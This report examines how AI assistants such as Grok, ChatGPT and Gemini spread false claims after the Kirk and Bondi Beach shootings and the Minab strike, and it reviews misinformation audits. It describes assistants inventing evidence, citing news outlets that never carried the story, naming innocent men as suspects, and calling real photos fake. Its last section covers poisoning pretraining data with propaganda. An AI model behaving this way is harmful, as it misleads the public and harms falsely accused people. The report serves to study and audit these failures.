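The researchers also read 240 responses in which two models had supported a false claim. In 43% of them, the models selected favorable evidence, left out contrary evidence or misrepresented facts. In about 12%, they invented evidence, nearly always when the user had demanded a piece of writing. Reasoning made both correct and incorrect answers more decisive.

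The claims were about health, science and general knowledge, where a model may have learned the truth in training. A model's training data doesn't cover the event in a question such as "why was the attack staged?", so the model would probably be even less likely to challenge the premise unless its search results contradicted it.

One remedy is to check a question's assumptions before answering it. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports that a weak check makes answers to general questions worse. The paper's instructions give the checking model retrieved text to work from. If the retrieved pages all repeated the staging story, such a check would probably confirm the assumption it was supposed to catch.

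## What did assistants say after the Charlie Kirk and Bondi Beach shootings?

Most of the recorded errors after these two attacks come from Grok, the assistant that Elon Musk's company xAI has built into X. Anyone on X can tag Grok in a post and get a public reply, so reporters can search its answers and count the mistakes. Answers from ChatGPT or Gemini usually reach only the person who asked. Reporters also have little reason to write about correct answers. For both reasons, we can't use these cases to estimate how often assistants fail, and Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* found that Grok 4 answered 95% of its questions about same-day news correctly in February 2026. We can still compare the particular answers in these cases with what was public at the time.

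### Charlie Kirk, September 2025

Conservative activist Charlie Kirk was taking questions at Utah Valley University when a gunman shot him at 12:23 p.m. on Wednesday, September 10. WBHM's *33 hours*, an NPR timeline, shows that official information was unreliable that afternoon. At 12:48 the university sent an alert that police had a suspect in custody. At 4:21 FBI director Kash Patel also announced that the "subject" was in custody, and at 5:59 he said the man had been released.

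Assistants made errors about both Kirk's death and the suspect's identity. President Trump announced the death at 2:40 p.m., a little over two hours after the shot. Authorities did not name the suspect, Tyler Robinson, until Friday morning, more than 42 hours after the shot.

Futurism recorded Grok denying Kirk's death, acknowledging it and then denying it again. When a user asked whether Kirk could have survived the wound, Grok replied that he "takes the roast in stride with a laugh". The user objected that the bullet had gone through Kirk's neck, and Grok answered that the clip was a meme with edited effects. Later replies cited official statements and acknowledged the death. By Thursday morning, Grok was again posting that Kirk was alive and that Fox, CNN and the New York Times had not reported his death.

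CBS News found a dozen Grok posts saying that Kirk was alive the day after he was shot. Other Grok posts gave the wrong date for the shooting or called the FBI's reward offer a hoax. Perplexity's bot on X described the shooting as a "hypothetical scenario" and suggested that a White House statement on Kirk's death was fake. Perplexity told CBS that the bot lacked improvements the company had made elsewhere, and removed it from X.

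Errors about the gunman arose differently, because nobody could have looked up the right name for almost two days. The most damaging rumor was that the gunman was Michael Mallinson, a 77-year-old retired banker who lives in Toronto and was there at the time. It may have started with an X account that posed as a Fox station in Reno, Nevada. *Fact-checking false claims about shooter's identity in Charlie Kirk shooting* (Abels, Tuquero and Briceño, 2025) quotes a post with more than 992,000 views that called Mallinson a member of the Utah Democratic Party and credited the news to Fox.

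When users asked Grok about the rumor, it named Mallinson as the alleged suspect, "based on verified reports from CNN, NYT, and Fox News". According to NewsGuard's *After Kirk Assassination, AI ‘Fact Checks’ Spread False Claims* (2025), none of the three had reported this. The viral post had mentioned only Fox, so Grok may have added the other two. CBS News counted ten posts in which Grok named the wrong person before the authorities named Robinson. Grok later posted that it had made a mistake, but the wrong name and face had already spread across X.

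Google's AI Overview, the summary that sometimes appears above search results, made a similar error late on Thursday evening. It identified Hunter Kozak, the last person to ask Kirk a question, as the FBI's person of interest. Google told CBS that its systems might have misinterpreted web content, which is plausible, since pages about Kozak that evening would often have mentioned the manhunt too. The error was gone by Friday morning.

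Shortly before 10 a.m. on Thursday, the FBI released photographs of a man in a hat and sunglasses and asked the public to identify him. Grok also generated "enhanced" versions of the photographs. A sheriff's office in Utah reposted one, then warned that it distorted the man's face and clothes. Software can't recover detail the camera didn't capture, so any detail Grok added was a guess. One AI-enhanced picture showed a man who looked much older than Robinson, who is 22.

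Grok's answers were inconsistent even after it had the right name. On Friday it told some users that Robinson was a registered Republican and others that he was a nonpartisan voter. Voter records list no party for him.

### Bondi Beach, December 2025

On December 14, two gunmen attacked a Hanukkah gathering at Bondi Beach in Sydney and killed 15 people. Ahmed al Ahmed, a Syrian-born shop owner, wrestled a gun from one of them. That same day, somebody registered thedailyaus.world, an address similar to that of a real news site, The Daily Aus. The site published an "exclusive interview" with Edward Crabtree, an invented IT professional whom it credited with taking the gun.

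The timing of events is better documented for Bondi Beach than for the Kirk shooting. The table takes the police's starting time from Atkinson's *Website spreads falsehoods about Bondi Beach hero's identity* (2025) and the other times from Indicator's *How the Crabtree conspiracy played out on X's Community Notes* and Startup Daily's *How AI played a central role in spreading misinformation* (2025).

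| Sydney time | What was public | What Grok posted about the hero |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6:40 p.m. Sunday | The attack begins, and Ahmed disarms a gunman about five minutes later | – |
| About 7:45 p.m. | Video of the struggle is on X | – |
| 9:46 p.m. | The Crabtree article is on X | – |
| About 11 p.m. | The TV network 7News has named Ahmed, and experts have called the site fake | – |
| 12:20 a.m. Monday | Nathan Ruser, an analyst, calls the Crabtree story AI-generated disinformation | – |
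| 12:25 a.m. | | It was Crabtree |
| The next hour or so | | More replies naming Crabtree, then some naming either man |
| Later that night | | The Crabtree story is fake news from a new website |
| 4 a.m. | | It was Crabtree |

The correction took only about an hour and a quarter, while false rumors usually take half a day or more to settle. Grok first named Crabtree almost an hour and a half after 7News had named Ahmed, so a shortage of true information can't explain the error.

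Information Age reports that when one user asked for the hero's real name, Grok correctly named Ahmed. A second user then gave it the text of the fake article, and Grok replied that Crabtree had disarmed the gunman and that Australia's prime minister had visited him in hospital. The article had invented the visit. This resembles the experiments in which researchers add one false document to those a model reads, except that Grok had just given the right answer.

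Startup Daily describes another way users got the name. A user who disliked a viral post about Ahmed replied that the hero was really Crabtree, then tagged Grok and asked who Edward Crabtree was. The question was leading, and a search for that name, like one for the gray van, would have found little except the rumor.

A careful reader could have spotted that the article was fake, because it put the attack on Saturday afternoon, a day early, and described a former police commissioner as still in office. But its web address was much more convincing than the kind Hu and colleagues gave their fabricated pages, such as totally-real-news.info, so it may have more easily fooled models that rely on addresses. People also got the story wrong. The Sydney Morning Herald's *Fake hero, wrong suspect* (2025) reports that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, at first credited a Jewish bystander.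 The Australian Financial Review's *The 5 fake Bondi attack stories spread by AI and social media* (2025) reports that CBS News picked up a false claim that one of the gunmen was an unconnected Sydney man with the same name.

### How Grok's answers changed when users objected

Users repeatedly corrected Grok after its first replies about Crabtree, and its answers gradually improved. When Information Age asked who had tackled the gunman, Grok named Ahmed and explained where the Crabtree story came from. But it still sometimes gave the false name, and it once mentioned Crabtree to a user asking about making a children's book.

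The most likely explanation is that each reply depends mainly on the thread where someone tags Grok and on what it retrieves at that moment. A correction in one thread would then not affect replies in the next. This would also explain why Grok accepted Kirk's death and then denied it again the next morning. xAI has not confirmed this explanation, and it answered reporters' questions about Bondi with an automatic message reading "Legacy Media Lies".

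Assistants sometimes corrected an error when a user objected in the same thread. Grok said that one scene from the Bondi Beach attack showed Cyclone Alfred, a storm that had hit Australia earlier in 2025, and withdrew the claim when another user asked it to look again. In the Kirk thread, a user's objection was accurate, but the assistant repeated its denial.

Published corrections have had mixed results too. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact tested assistants before and after it published articles on false claims. After its articles on a fake Ryanair picture and a miscaptioned political video, every assistant that had been wrong answered correctly. Grok also dropped a quotation it had wrongly attributed to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but its new answer denied that he was the mayor.

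### Real pictures called fake, and a fake called real

Grok made some of its strangest errors about the video of Ahmed, which news organizations had verified. It told one user that the clip was an old video of a man climbing a palm tree, possibly to trim it, and that it "may be staged". Eurovision News Spotlight's *The Bondi Beach terror attack* reproduces the full reply, which also said searches had found no verified location or date. In another reply, Grok said a picture of Ahmed showed an Israeli hostage of Hamas, and cited CNN.

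The errors about Arsen Ostrovsky did more to support a conspiracy theory. Ostrovsky, a lawyer grazed by a bullet, gave television interviews at the scene with blood on his face. Some people called him a "crisis actor", someone who pretends to be a victim. Grok labeled a genuine photograph of him "staged" or "fake", according to The Star's *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting* (2025), an AFP report that cites NewsGuard.

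Then a fabricated picture appeared showing a make-up artist painting blood on a smiling Ostrovsky. Grok told a user on Monday that the picture showed no signs of AI. On Tuesday, a reporter asked ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot about it for Gizmodo's *AI Image Falsely Suggests Bondi Beach Terror Attack Was Staged*, and all three called it real. ChatGPT praised its "natural human anatomy", although the make-up artist seems to have an extra finger. Free AI detectors did no better, and one rated the picture 99.4% likely to be real.

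Gemini succeeded because it could check for SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's image tools add to their output. That check works only on pictures from Google's tools, so a picture without the mark could still be fake. Grok called the real picture fake and the fake one real, and both errors helped the people who said the attack was staged.

ChatGPT and Claude mistook the picture for a scene from a film or television set, which is what it was made to look like. They didn't say that anyone had staged the attack, but conspiracy theorists on X could use such answers as proof that someone had.

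### The school in Minab, February 2026

The same kind of error recurred in the war with Iran. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war, US strikes hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. Iranian authorities reported about 170 deaths, at least 110 of them schoolchildren, according to *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026). The strike was among the biggest stories of that weekend, and Eurovision News Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines* notes that news reports quoted the town's mayor as saying three airstrikes had hit the school. *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it for Iran War*, by the Persian-language fact-checkers at Factnameh, documents that when users asked Grok about footage from the site, it said the videos came from a 2014 attack on a school in Peshawar, Pakistan.

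Days later, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves. The photograph was authentic, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1493* notes that researchers verified where it was taken. Some opposition accounts run by Iranians abroad called it AI-generated. A Guardian article excerpted on longform.social reports that Gemini placed the graves in Kahramanmaraş, Turkey, after the 2023 earthquake, while Grok placed them in a Jakarta cemetery for Covid victims in July 2021. Grok gave a different explanation in other replies.

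All three wrong places belong to events from before the war, possibly because a model that doesn't search, or finds no match, answers from the most similar old picture in its training data. Answering "I don't know" would have been accurate in each case.

The wording of the question also matters. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, told Factnameh that Grok guesses what an image shows partly from the words people use to ask about it. Factnameh gave the example of an AI-generated video of a barrage of falling missiles. Grok called it real footage of Iranian strikes on Israel and gave a date when asked in English, but linked it to Gaza when asked in Arabic.

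### Sorting the errors by cause

Most of these errors had one of four causes: no true information existed yet, the assistant used a false page or post, it misread an image, or it accepted a user's premise. The denials of Kirk's death had a fifth cause, which was that the assistant didn't use true reports that were easy to find. ChatGPT denied Maduro's capture in January 2026 for the same reason.

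| Error | Likely cause | Conspiratorial? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok names Mallinson as Kirk's killer | No true information yet, and a false post | No |
| Google names Kozak as the person of interest | No true information yet | No |
| Grok "enhances" the FBI's photographs | No true information yet | No |
| Grok and Perplexity deny Kirk's death | True reports not used; Grok also misread the video | Mostly no |
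| Google places Kirk on a list of Ukraine's enemies | Probably a false page | Yes, by implication |
| Grok credits Crabtree | False page, and users' premises accepted | No |
| Grok sees a palm tree, a hostage and a cyclone | Image misread | Mostly no |
| Grok calls Ostrovsky's photograph staged | Image misread, perhaps with a user's premise | Yes |
| Four assistants call the fake make-up picture real | Image misread | No, though it supported a conspiracy theory |
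| Grok and Gemini misplace the pictures from Minab | Image misread | No |

Only the first three errors came before any search could have found the answer, and even then an assistant could have replied that the police had not named anyone. In nearly all the other cases, somebody had already published the truth or enough to cast doubt on the false claim. Data voids therefore explain fewer of these errors than their timing might suggest, although a sample of reported failures can't give the true proportions. The causes are also inferences from public replies, since none of the companies released records of what its assistant searched for or read.

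The claim about Ukraine comes closest to a conspiracy theory. After the shooting, pro-Kremlin sources claimed that Kirk had been on Myrotvorets, a Ukrainian database of supposed enemies of the state. They cited a Google AI summary stating that Ukrainians had added him in 2024, "prior to his assassination". NewsGuard searched the database and did not find him, and Google said the summary broke its policies.

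The Crabtree story was disinformation, because whoever built the website set out to deceive, but it didn't blame the attack on a secret plot. Grok didn't allege a plot either when it mistakenly called the Kirk video "edited or staged satire." Meanwhile, conspiracy theorists were arguing that the video was AI-generated and the whole shooting staged. eNCA's *False AI 'fact-checks' stir online chaos after Kirk assassination* reports that Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, analyzed several of the videos and found no sign of tampering.

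## How often do assistants repeat recent false claims?

Grok's mistakes after the Kirk and Bondi Beach shootings don't show how often it was wrong, because nobody counted the answers it got right. To estimate a rate, auditors ask several assistants about a fixed list of false claims and score every answer. The published rates range from about 7% to 35%. Much of that variation is probably because the auditors used different claims, question wording and definitions of failure.

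### NewsGuard's audits

For each regular audit, NewsGuard chooses ten false claims that are spreading online at the time and writes three prompts about each. *Risky AI* (Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026) defines the three kinds. An "innocent" prompt asks neutrally whether the claim is true. A leading prompt assumes the claim is true and asks for details. A "malign actor" prompt is meant to produce falsehoods, for example by asking for a radio script that presents the claim as fact. An answer counts as a debunk if it identifies the claim as false and gives accurate information, as a non-response if it avoids the prompt, and as false if it repeats the claim with authority.

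In June 2025, NewsGuard put its 30 prompts to 11 chatbots. Among the 330 answers, Talbot and Olson (2025), in *AI False Claims Monitor*, counted 94 false answers (28%), 38 non-responses (12%) and 198 debunks (60%). That month's breaking news included the outbreak of war between Israel and Iran and the shooting of two state lawmakers in Minnesota.

The false claim that the chatbots repeated most often was that China had secretly flown a military cargo plane into Iran. People spreading it posted a screenshot from the tracking site Flightradar24 that showed a plane above Iran. The flight belonged to Cargolux, a Luxembourg airline, and the site's spokesman told NewsGuard that no Cargolux plane had entered Iranian airspace. Six days after the claim first appeared, six of the 11 chatbots repeated it as fact.

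Talbot and Olson blame results like this on reliable information arriving late, but in this case two reliable outlets, the Telegraph in Britain and News.com.au in Australia, had carried the story. NewsGuard scores News.com.au 100 out of 100 for reliability, so an assistant that chose its sources by NewsGuard's ratings could still have got the answer wrong.

The next table compares the June figures with those in NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) and *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). The last column gives the share of answers that were false, excluding non-answers.

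| Audit | False answers | Non-answers | Debunks | False share of answers given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% | 32% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 21% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

Between August 2024 and August 2025, the share of false answers nearly doubled and non-answers disappeared. NewsGuard links the two changes, explaining that chatbots used to cite their training cutoff or decline to discuss sensitive topics, but answered every prompt once they could search the web. In August 2024, they declined 31 of every 100 prompts. A year later they declined none, and gave 17 more false answers and 14 more debunks per 100 prompts.

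A count of errors can therefore rise while an assistant also gives more correct answers. NewsGuard (2025) announced in a press release that the "average fail rate doubles", but that rate counted only falsehoods. The fail rate as NewsGuard normally defines it, which includes non-answers, had fallen from 49% to 35%. Whether the chatbots improved depends on whether refusals count as failures.

The last column helps to separate the two effects. If the chatbots had answered every prompt in 2025 but kept the 2024 error rate for answers given, the false share would have risen from 18% to 26%, about half of the actual rise to 35%. Live search may explain the other half by making the chatbots more likely to accept false claims. Alternatively, the prompts they used to decline may have been the hard ones, in which case they are no worse at the rest.

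A third possibility is that the claims in August 2025 happened to be harder. The false share rose by 15 points between July and August 2025, nearly as much as in the whole year, and the chatbots are unlikely to have changed that much in a month. NewsGuard also tested 11 chatbots in July and ten in August. Every chatbot gets the same ten claims, so a single claim that all of them repeated in response to all three prompts would add ten points to the monthly figure. Establishing a trend would take many months of audits, and the four months in the table do not show a steady one.

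Scores for individual chatbots are even less reliable, since each is based on only 30 answers. NewsGuard did not name the chatbots until its August 2025 audit. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* reports that Inflection's assistant had the highest rate of false answers, at 57%, followed by Perplexity at 47%. Between August 2024 and August 2025, Gemini's rate rose from 7% to 17%, or from two false answers to five. Claude's did not change, and The Decoder puts it at 10%, or three answers. Perplexity's change is harder to attribute to chance, because all of its answers in August 2024 were debunks, and a year later 14 of 30 repeated a false claim.

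NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) gives a rate of "more than 28%" for 11 chatbots, about the same as in June 2025. The web page for the *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — May 2026* (2026) lists the chatbots but gives no rate, and readers have to fill in a form to download the report.

NewsGuard also audited three voice assistants in February 2026, and this time it published results by type of prompt. It tested 20 claims with all three kinds of prompt, so each assistant gave 60 answers. Gemini Live repeated the false claim in 14 answers, ChatGPT Voice in 13, and Amazon's Alexa+ in none. Malign prompts were a third of the total but produced 19 of the 27 false answers.

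The voice assistants gave false answers to eight of the 80 neutral and leading prompts, or 10%. If text chatbots' false answers were split the same way across prompt types, January's 28% would fall to about 12% for people who were not trying to produce a falsehood. This estimate is rough because voice assistants may search less than text chatbots, and half of the claims were about health or American politics, where the voice assistants made fewer mistakes than on foreign disinformation.

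### Six chatbots against four search engines

In mid-July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard ran a test without malign prompts. NewsGuard supplied 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025, along with its fact-check of each. The researchers wrote a neutral question and a leading question about each narrative. NewsGuard's staff typed the 30 questions into ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access. NPR entered the same questions into Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and the Russian search engine Yandex, and did the scoring.

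NPR's journalists checked whether each answer opened with an accurate reply or a challenge to the false premise, whether it accurately analyzed the premise or the sources at any point, and whether it reached the right conclusion. An answer that met all three criteria counted as a debunk, one that met none counted as a complete failure, and any other was "muddled".

The chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. All of them rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery in Kyiv, which Russia had actually shelled. According to *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), 12 of the 180 answers, or 7%, failed to challenge the narrative at all. The remaining answers, nearly a fifth, were muddled.

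One of Meta AI's answers shows why scoring is difficult. Meta AI was asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers who had received medical treatment in France had stayed there illegally. It attributed the claim to the French magazine Le Point, which had published no such story. The source was a video that impersonated the magazine. In its sixth paragraph, Meta AI added that it could find no official confirmation. A careful reader would end up doubtful, but a reader who stopped after the first paragraph would believe that a respected magazine had reported the story. So the failure rate in this test is 7% if people read the whole answer, or about 25% if they stop early.

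NPR counted a page of search results as a failure only if every relevant link on it repeated the falsehood uncritically. By that standard, search engines failed on 18 of 120 pages, or 15%. The chatbots failed 12 times, but would have failed 27 times at the search engines' rate. Similarly, in Rutherford's experiment, Perplexity misled people less often than Google did when good sources were scarce.

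The comparison has weaknesses, though. A list of links passed if it included one relevant page that didn't repeat the falsehood, even if the user would have clicked on another. One late caveat could keep a chatbot's answer from being counted as a complete failure. Some of the narratives were Russian and one of the four search engines was Yandex, but the published total doesn't show how many of the 18 failures came from Yandex. With only 15 narratives, two or three unusual ones could account for much of the gap.

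AI summaries above the search results debunked most of the narratives but did worse than the links below them. Google's summary appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and was usually right. Bing's appeared for fewer than half and usually failed to debunk the claim. DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Abu-Fadel counts 62 summaries in all, so the figures for Bing and DuckDuckGo are each based on about two dozen answers at most.

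Chatbots did much better in NPR's test than in NewsGuard's own audits, partly because NPR's test left out malign prompts. The choice of chatbots may also have helped. NPR tested the six most widely used in the United States, while NewsGuard's list included Inflection's, which had the worst score in 2025. Timing probably matters too, because NewsGuard tests claims in the month they are spreading, while some of NPR's had been online for seven months, long enough for fact-checkers to publish and for search engines to find their work. The result is encouraging about propaganda that people have had time to refute, but it is much weaker evidence about how chatbots handle a rumor that is six hours old.

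### Before and after a fact-check

In a trial that began in February 2026, Full Fact's reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were checking. They asked five models the question just before publishing their article and again afterwards. The models were ChatGPT 5, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The charity reported 39 major errors in the first five months, 33 from before publication and six from after. Each entry on its list covers one claim, and several models often got the same claim wrong. For example, three Gemini models and ChatGPT all said that a video of a September 2025 march showed one in May 2026. Full Fact doesn't say how many claims it asked about, so readers can't calculate an error rate.

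Grok appears in 23 of the 33 entries, and 27 of the 33 involve pictures or videos. These include an AI-generated photograph of a human chain around an Iranian power plant, a video game clip that ChatGPT mistook for Israeli air defenses, and a fire in Glasgow that Grok and ChatGPT placed in Tel Aviv. Many of these errors are the same kind as the misplaced graves from Minab, and better text sources might not have prevented them.

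Five of the six errors after publication were repeats of earlier ones. Two Gemini models still said that a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II Moon mission was real, while Grok and a third Gemini model had corrected themselves using the fact-check. Gemini 3.1 Pro still described real footage of a 2020 market fire as AI-generated. Grok repeated its errors about an AI-generated protest video and the human chain. In the one new error, Grok denied that Zohran Mamdani was mayor of New York.

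If Full Fact repeated every question, the errors persisted for five of 33 claims and were corrected for the other 28, which would be a good result for fact-checking. But Full Fact reports corrections only in "some cases", so the true proportion may be lower. The trial also had no comparison group of claims that nobody fact-checked, so some answers may have improved because accurate news reports had appeared, or because models can answer the same question differently from one day to the next. There is better evidence that fact-checking helped in the several cases where a model cited Full Fact's own article, including one about a fake picture of a Jewish charity's ambulances on fire.

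### Old conspiracy theories and fresh ones

The audits so far mostly concern false reports of events. In *Just Asking Questions*, FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues (2026) tested a deliberate mix of old and new conspiracy theories. Five had circulated for at least 15 years, including the theories that someone other than Lee Harvey Oswald killed John F. Kennedy and that the September 11 attacks were an inside job. The four emerging ones were that Democrats created Hurricane Milton, that Haitian immigrants were eating household pets, that Donald Trump staged the Butler shooting, and that he rigged the 2024 election. Some of these were only days or weeks old.

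The researchers wrote five to 15 questions per theory in the voice of a casually curious person and put them to seven chatbots between October 30 and December 16, 2024. They coded each answer for ten features, such as whether it countered the theory with facts, pointed to verified sources or gave the theory and the evidence equal weight.

The age of a theory did not predict how well assistants answered questions about it. The oldest theory, about Kennedy, got the most evasive answers, perhaps because real questions about the assassination remain open. The theory about Hurricane Milton, which was a few weeks old, got some of the firmest rebuttals. The two recent theories about Trump got weaker answers, with fewer facts and fewer verified sources, partly because Gemini 1.5 Flash gave a stock refusal to 36 questions, many of them political.

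FitzGerald and colleagues suspect that companies build defenses for particular topics, especially racism and national traumas such as September 11. This is a guess from the pattern of answers, since they could not see the companies' rules. If they are right, assistants would resist a new theory when it resembles an old one. The hurricane story might be an example, since people have long claimed that the government secretly sprays chemicals into the sky. For a theory about an event with no such precedent, the answer would depend on what the search finds.

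Chatbots countered the conspiracy theory about as often when the question was leading (78% of answers) as when it was neutral (73%). That may be because a question such as "Why did the CIA kill JFK?" clearly refers to a conspiracy theory. A crisis rumor that sounds like ordinary news would be harder for a model to recognize.

These results don't describe current products, because companies have since replaced every model whose version the paper names, including ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo and Grok-2 Mini. Perplexity performed most consistently in the study but was one of the worst in NewsGuard's audit the following summer. The two tests differ too much to prove that Perplexity declined, but a ranking from one year is not a reliable guide to the next.

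### What the companies say, and what the auditors answer

Axios reported that none of the ten companies replied when NewsGuard asked about its August 2025 results. The companies said more about the two tests in the summer of 2026.

Google told Full Fact that the trial had used out-of-date Gemini models through a developer channel, and that most people use AI differently. OpenAI also objected that using its programming interface is different from using ChatGPT normally. This is a reasonable complaint, because developer access can come with different search tools, instructions and models from the app. Full Fact answered that outsiders can't tell which version people get in an app, so it sampled three Gemini models. Old models don't explain all the errors, since the newest of the three, Gemini 3.1 Pro, appears in seven of the 33 errors before publication.

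Google added that when it put the same claims to the Gemini website, the answers "consistently debunked" them. But Google ran this test after Full Fact had contacted it, when the fact-checks were already online, so the results are weak evidence of what people would have been told earlier.

OpenAI's other objection is probably the strongest. Full Fact gave the models links to social media posts, not the image or video files. A model that can't open a post may have to guess what the picture shows from the words around it, and 27 of the 33 claims involved a picture or video. Some people surely paste links into ChatGPT, but the trial may exaggerate how badly the models read images.

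Google also disputed NPR's findings, saying that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links, and that the questions were "rare" and unlike normal use. DuckDuckGo made a similar criticism. Microsoft said that its answers draw on search results and that it encourages users to check the sources. The failed questions that NPR had shared with Microsoft stopped producing a summary. Such fixes help the next person who asks the same question, but they also mean that auditors can't reuse those questions for a second test.

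After an attack, an obscure name can become a popular search within hours, as happened with Sutherland Springs. Google's objection that few people ask about any particular piece of propaganda is right for a normal week but weaker at such times.

NewsGuard defends its harsher prompts in *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* by arguing that real users include people looking for support for what they already believe and propagandists looking for material. That justifies testing malign prompts, but not adding their results to those from neutral prompts and presenting the total as the chance that a chatbot will misinform someone, since a propagandist who asks for a false script is not misled by getting one. NewsGuard also says that anyone who repeats its audit weeks later should expect different answers, because fact-checks will have appeared in the meantime. This is plausible and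 agrees with Full Fact's experience, but it makes the original numbers hard to check.

NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in high error rates, since it sells ratings of news sites and data on false claims. But two things count in its favor. NPR scored the July 2026 answers itself, using NewsGuard's claims and fact-checks, and published a result favorable to the chatbots. NPR also reports that Morgan Wack, who has audited some of the same models with similar claims, found failure rates in a similar range. The bigger worry is that NewsGuard chooses the claims and prompts and does not publish them in full.

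### From audits to ordinary questions

It is tempting to average these results into one error rate. The next table shows why the average would mean little.

| Audit | Claims | Questions | Failure | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | Ten spreading at the time | Neutral, leading and malign | Repeats the claim | Over 28% |
| NPR, July 2026 | 15 from foreign states, up to seven months old | Neutral and leading | Never challenges the claim | 7% |
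| Full Fact, 2026 | Those it was about to debunk, mostly images | Neutral | Major error | 39 errors, no rate |
| FitzGerald and colleagues, late 2024 | Nine conspiracy theories | Neutral and leading | No single measure | 73–78% of answers countered the theory |

Fail rates also vary by language. Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025), in *AI Misinformation Monitor*, ran NewsGuard's audit in seven languages and found fail rates above 50% in Russian and Chinese, counting non-answers as failures. The other audits in the table used English.

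None of these auditors took their questions from what people actually ask. The closest thing to a test on everyday news is *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026), the study in which Grok 4 scored 95%. On 14 days in February 2026, the researchers generated a total of 2,100 questions from each day's BBC reports in six languages and gave them to six models. Four of the six got more than 90% right, and GPT-5 got 85%. The questions were multiple choice, and in a check on one day's questions, scores fell by 16 to 17 points when the models had to answer in their own words.

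More than 70% of the errors happened because the search found nothing useful or found a page about the same subject with different details. Hu and colleagues traced most failures to how models used the evidence, but their questions needed more reasoning than questions about that morning's news, and the answers were well documented and so easier to find.

Suzgun and colleagues also altered some of the questions so that each contained one small falsehood, such as a quotation credited to the wrong person. Four of the models scored between 19% and 70% on these questions, down from between 88% and 96% on ordinary ones. According to Stanford HAI, Grok 4 scored highest on the altered questions and GPT-5 lowest. Gemini 3 Pro detected the falsehood 80% of the time but chose the right answer only 55% of the time. Chatbots that easily reject a famous conspiracy theory can therefore miss a small mistake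 in a question about today's news. Many crisis rumors are small mistakes of that sort, such as a wrong name for the gunman.

The chance that an assistant's answer to a news question repeats a false claim is the share of news questions about such claims multiplied by how often assistants repeat them. Assistants may repeat them 7% to 28% of the time, based on results from NPR and from NewsGuard in January. None of these studies measured the share of questions about false claims, so the shares used here are invented. If one news question in 100 concerns a circulating falsehood on a quiet day, assistants would repeat a falsehood in 7 to 28 of every 10,000 answers about the news. If 30 in 100 concern a rumor on the evening after an attack, the figure would be 210 to 840. The true range for that evening could be higher, because both audits include claims that had been online for days or longer.

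Even a low rate can affect many people. Suzgun and colleagues cite surveys in which about one in ten American adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes, and about half of those users said they had seen information there that they thought was inaccurate. The second figure relies on users' own judgment, so the share who actually saw inaccurate information could be higher or lower.

Another limitation of the NewsGuard and NPR audits is that they tested only false claims, so a chatbot that called all surprising news a hoax would get a perfect score. Neither audit would have penalized ChatGPT for denying that the United States had captured Maduro, or Perplexity for suggesting that reports of the raid were misinformation. Full Fact found one error of this kind, when Gemini 3.1 Pro called the real footage of the market fire a fake.

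## Can a rumor stay in a model after it has been corrected?

A model stores what it learns in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and these stay the same until somebody trains it again. A rumor learned in training could therefore remain in the model after the pages it came from are gone. This matters most when an assistant answers without searching, or when its search finds little.

### From a web page to a model's weights

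Suppose a blog repeats the rumor about the gray van. The post can enter training data only if a crawler, a program that visits and copies web pages, can find and read it. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive that releases about two billion pages a month. They remove duplicates and pages they consider low in quality, then train the model on the rest.

The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab traced propaganda along this path in *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026). The researchers gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model without the usual training for conversation, the first sentence of a known article and checked whether it wrote the rest. The web archive Common Crawl held at least 17 copies of a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed US "biolabs" in Ukraine, and the model reproduced it almost word for word. The archive also held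 nearly 10,000 pages from a site belonging to the Russian operation Doppelgänger, but the researchers could not get the model to reproduce any of them. Some Chinese propaganda sites left only empty pages in the archive because they loaded their text with JavaScript, which Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run.

Archiving a page doesn't guarantee that a model can recite it. But the test detects only text that a model memorized nearly verbatim, and a model may learn a story without its wording. The researchers also could not test the Pravda network's influence on the weights, because Llama's training data ended in December 2023. The network's English-language site had 37 pages in Common Crawl in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab says these pages will "almost certainly" skew future models, but this evidence doesn't support that much certainty, since developers' filters may remove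 them.

False text can also enter training data through reputable pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) show in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that text posted in public discussion areas on other people's websites can feasibly get into training data. They also built a method for estimating how much of the added text survives crawling and filtering. Comments that repeat a rumor under an accurate news report could presumably get in the same way, even if no one intended to influence a model.

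### A cutoff in the middle of a rumor

On January 6, 2020, during Australia's bushfires, police in New South Wales reported that 183 people faced legal action, including 24 charged over fires they had allegedly lit on purpose. Facebook posts that month turned this into "183 arsonists were arrested". On January 10, the researchers Timothy Graham and Tobias Keller published an analysis of the arson claims in The Conversation.

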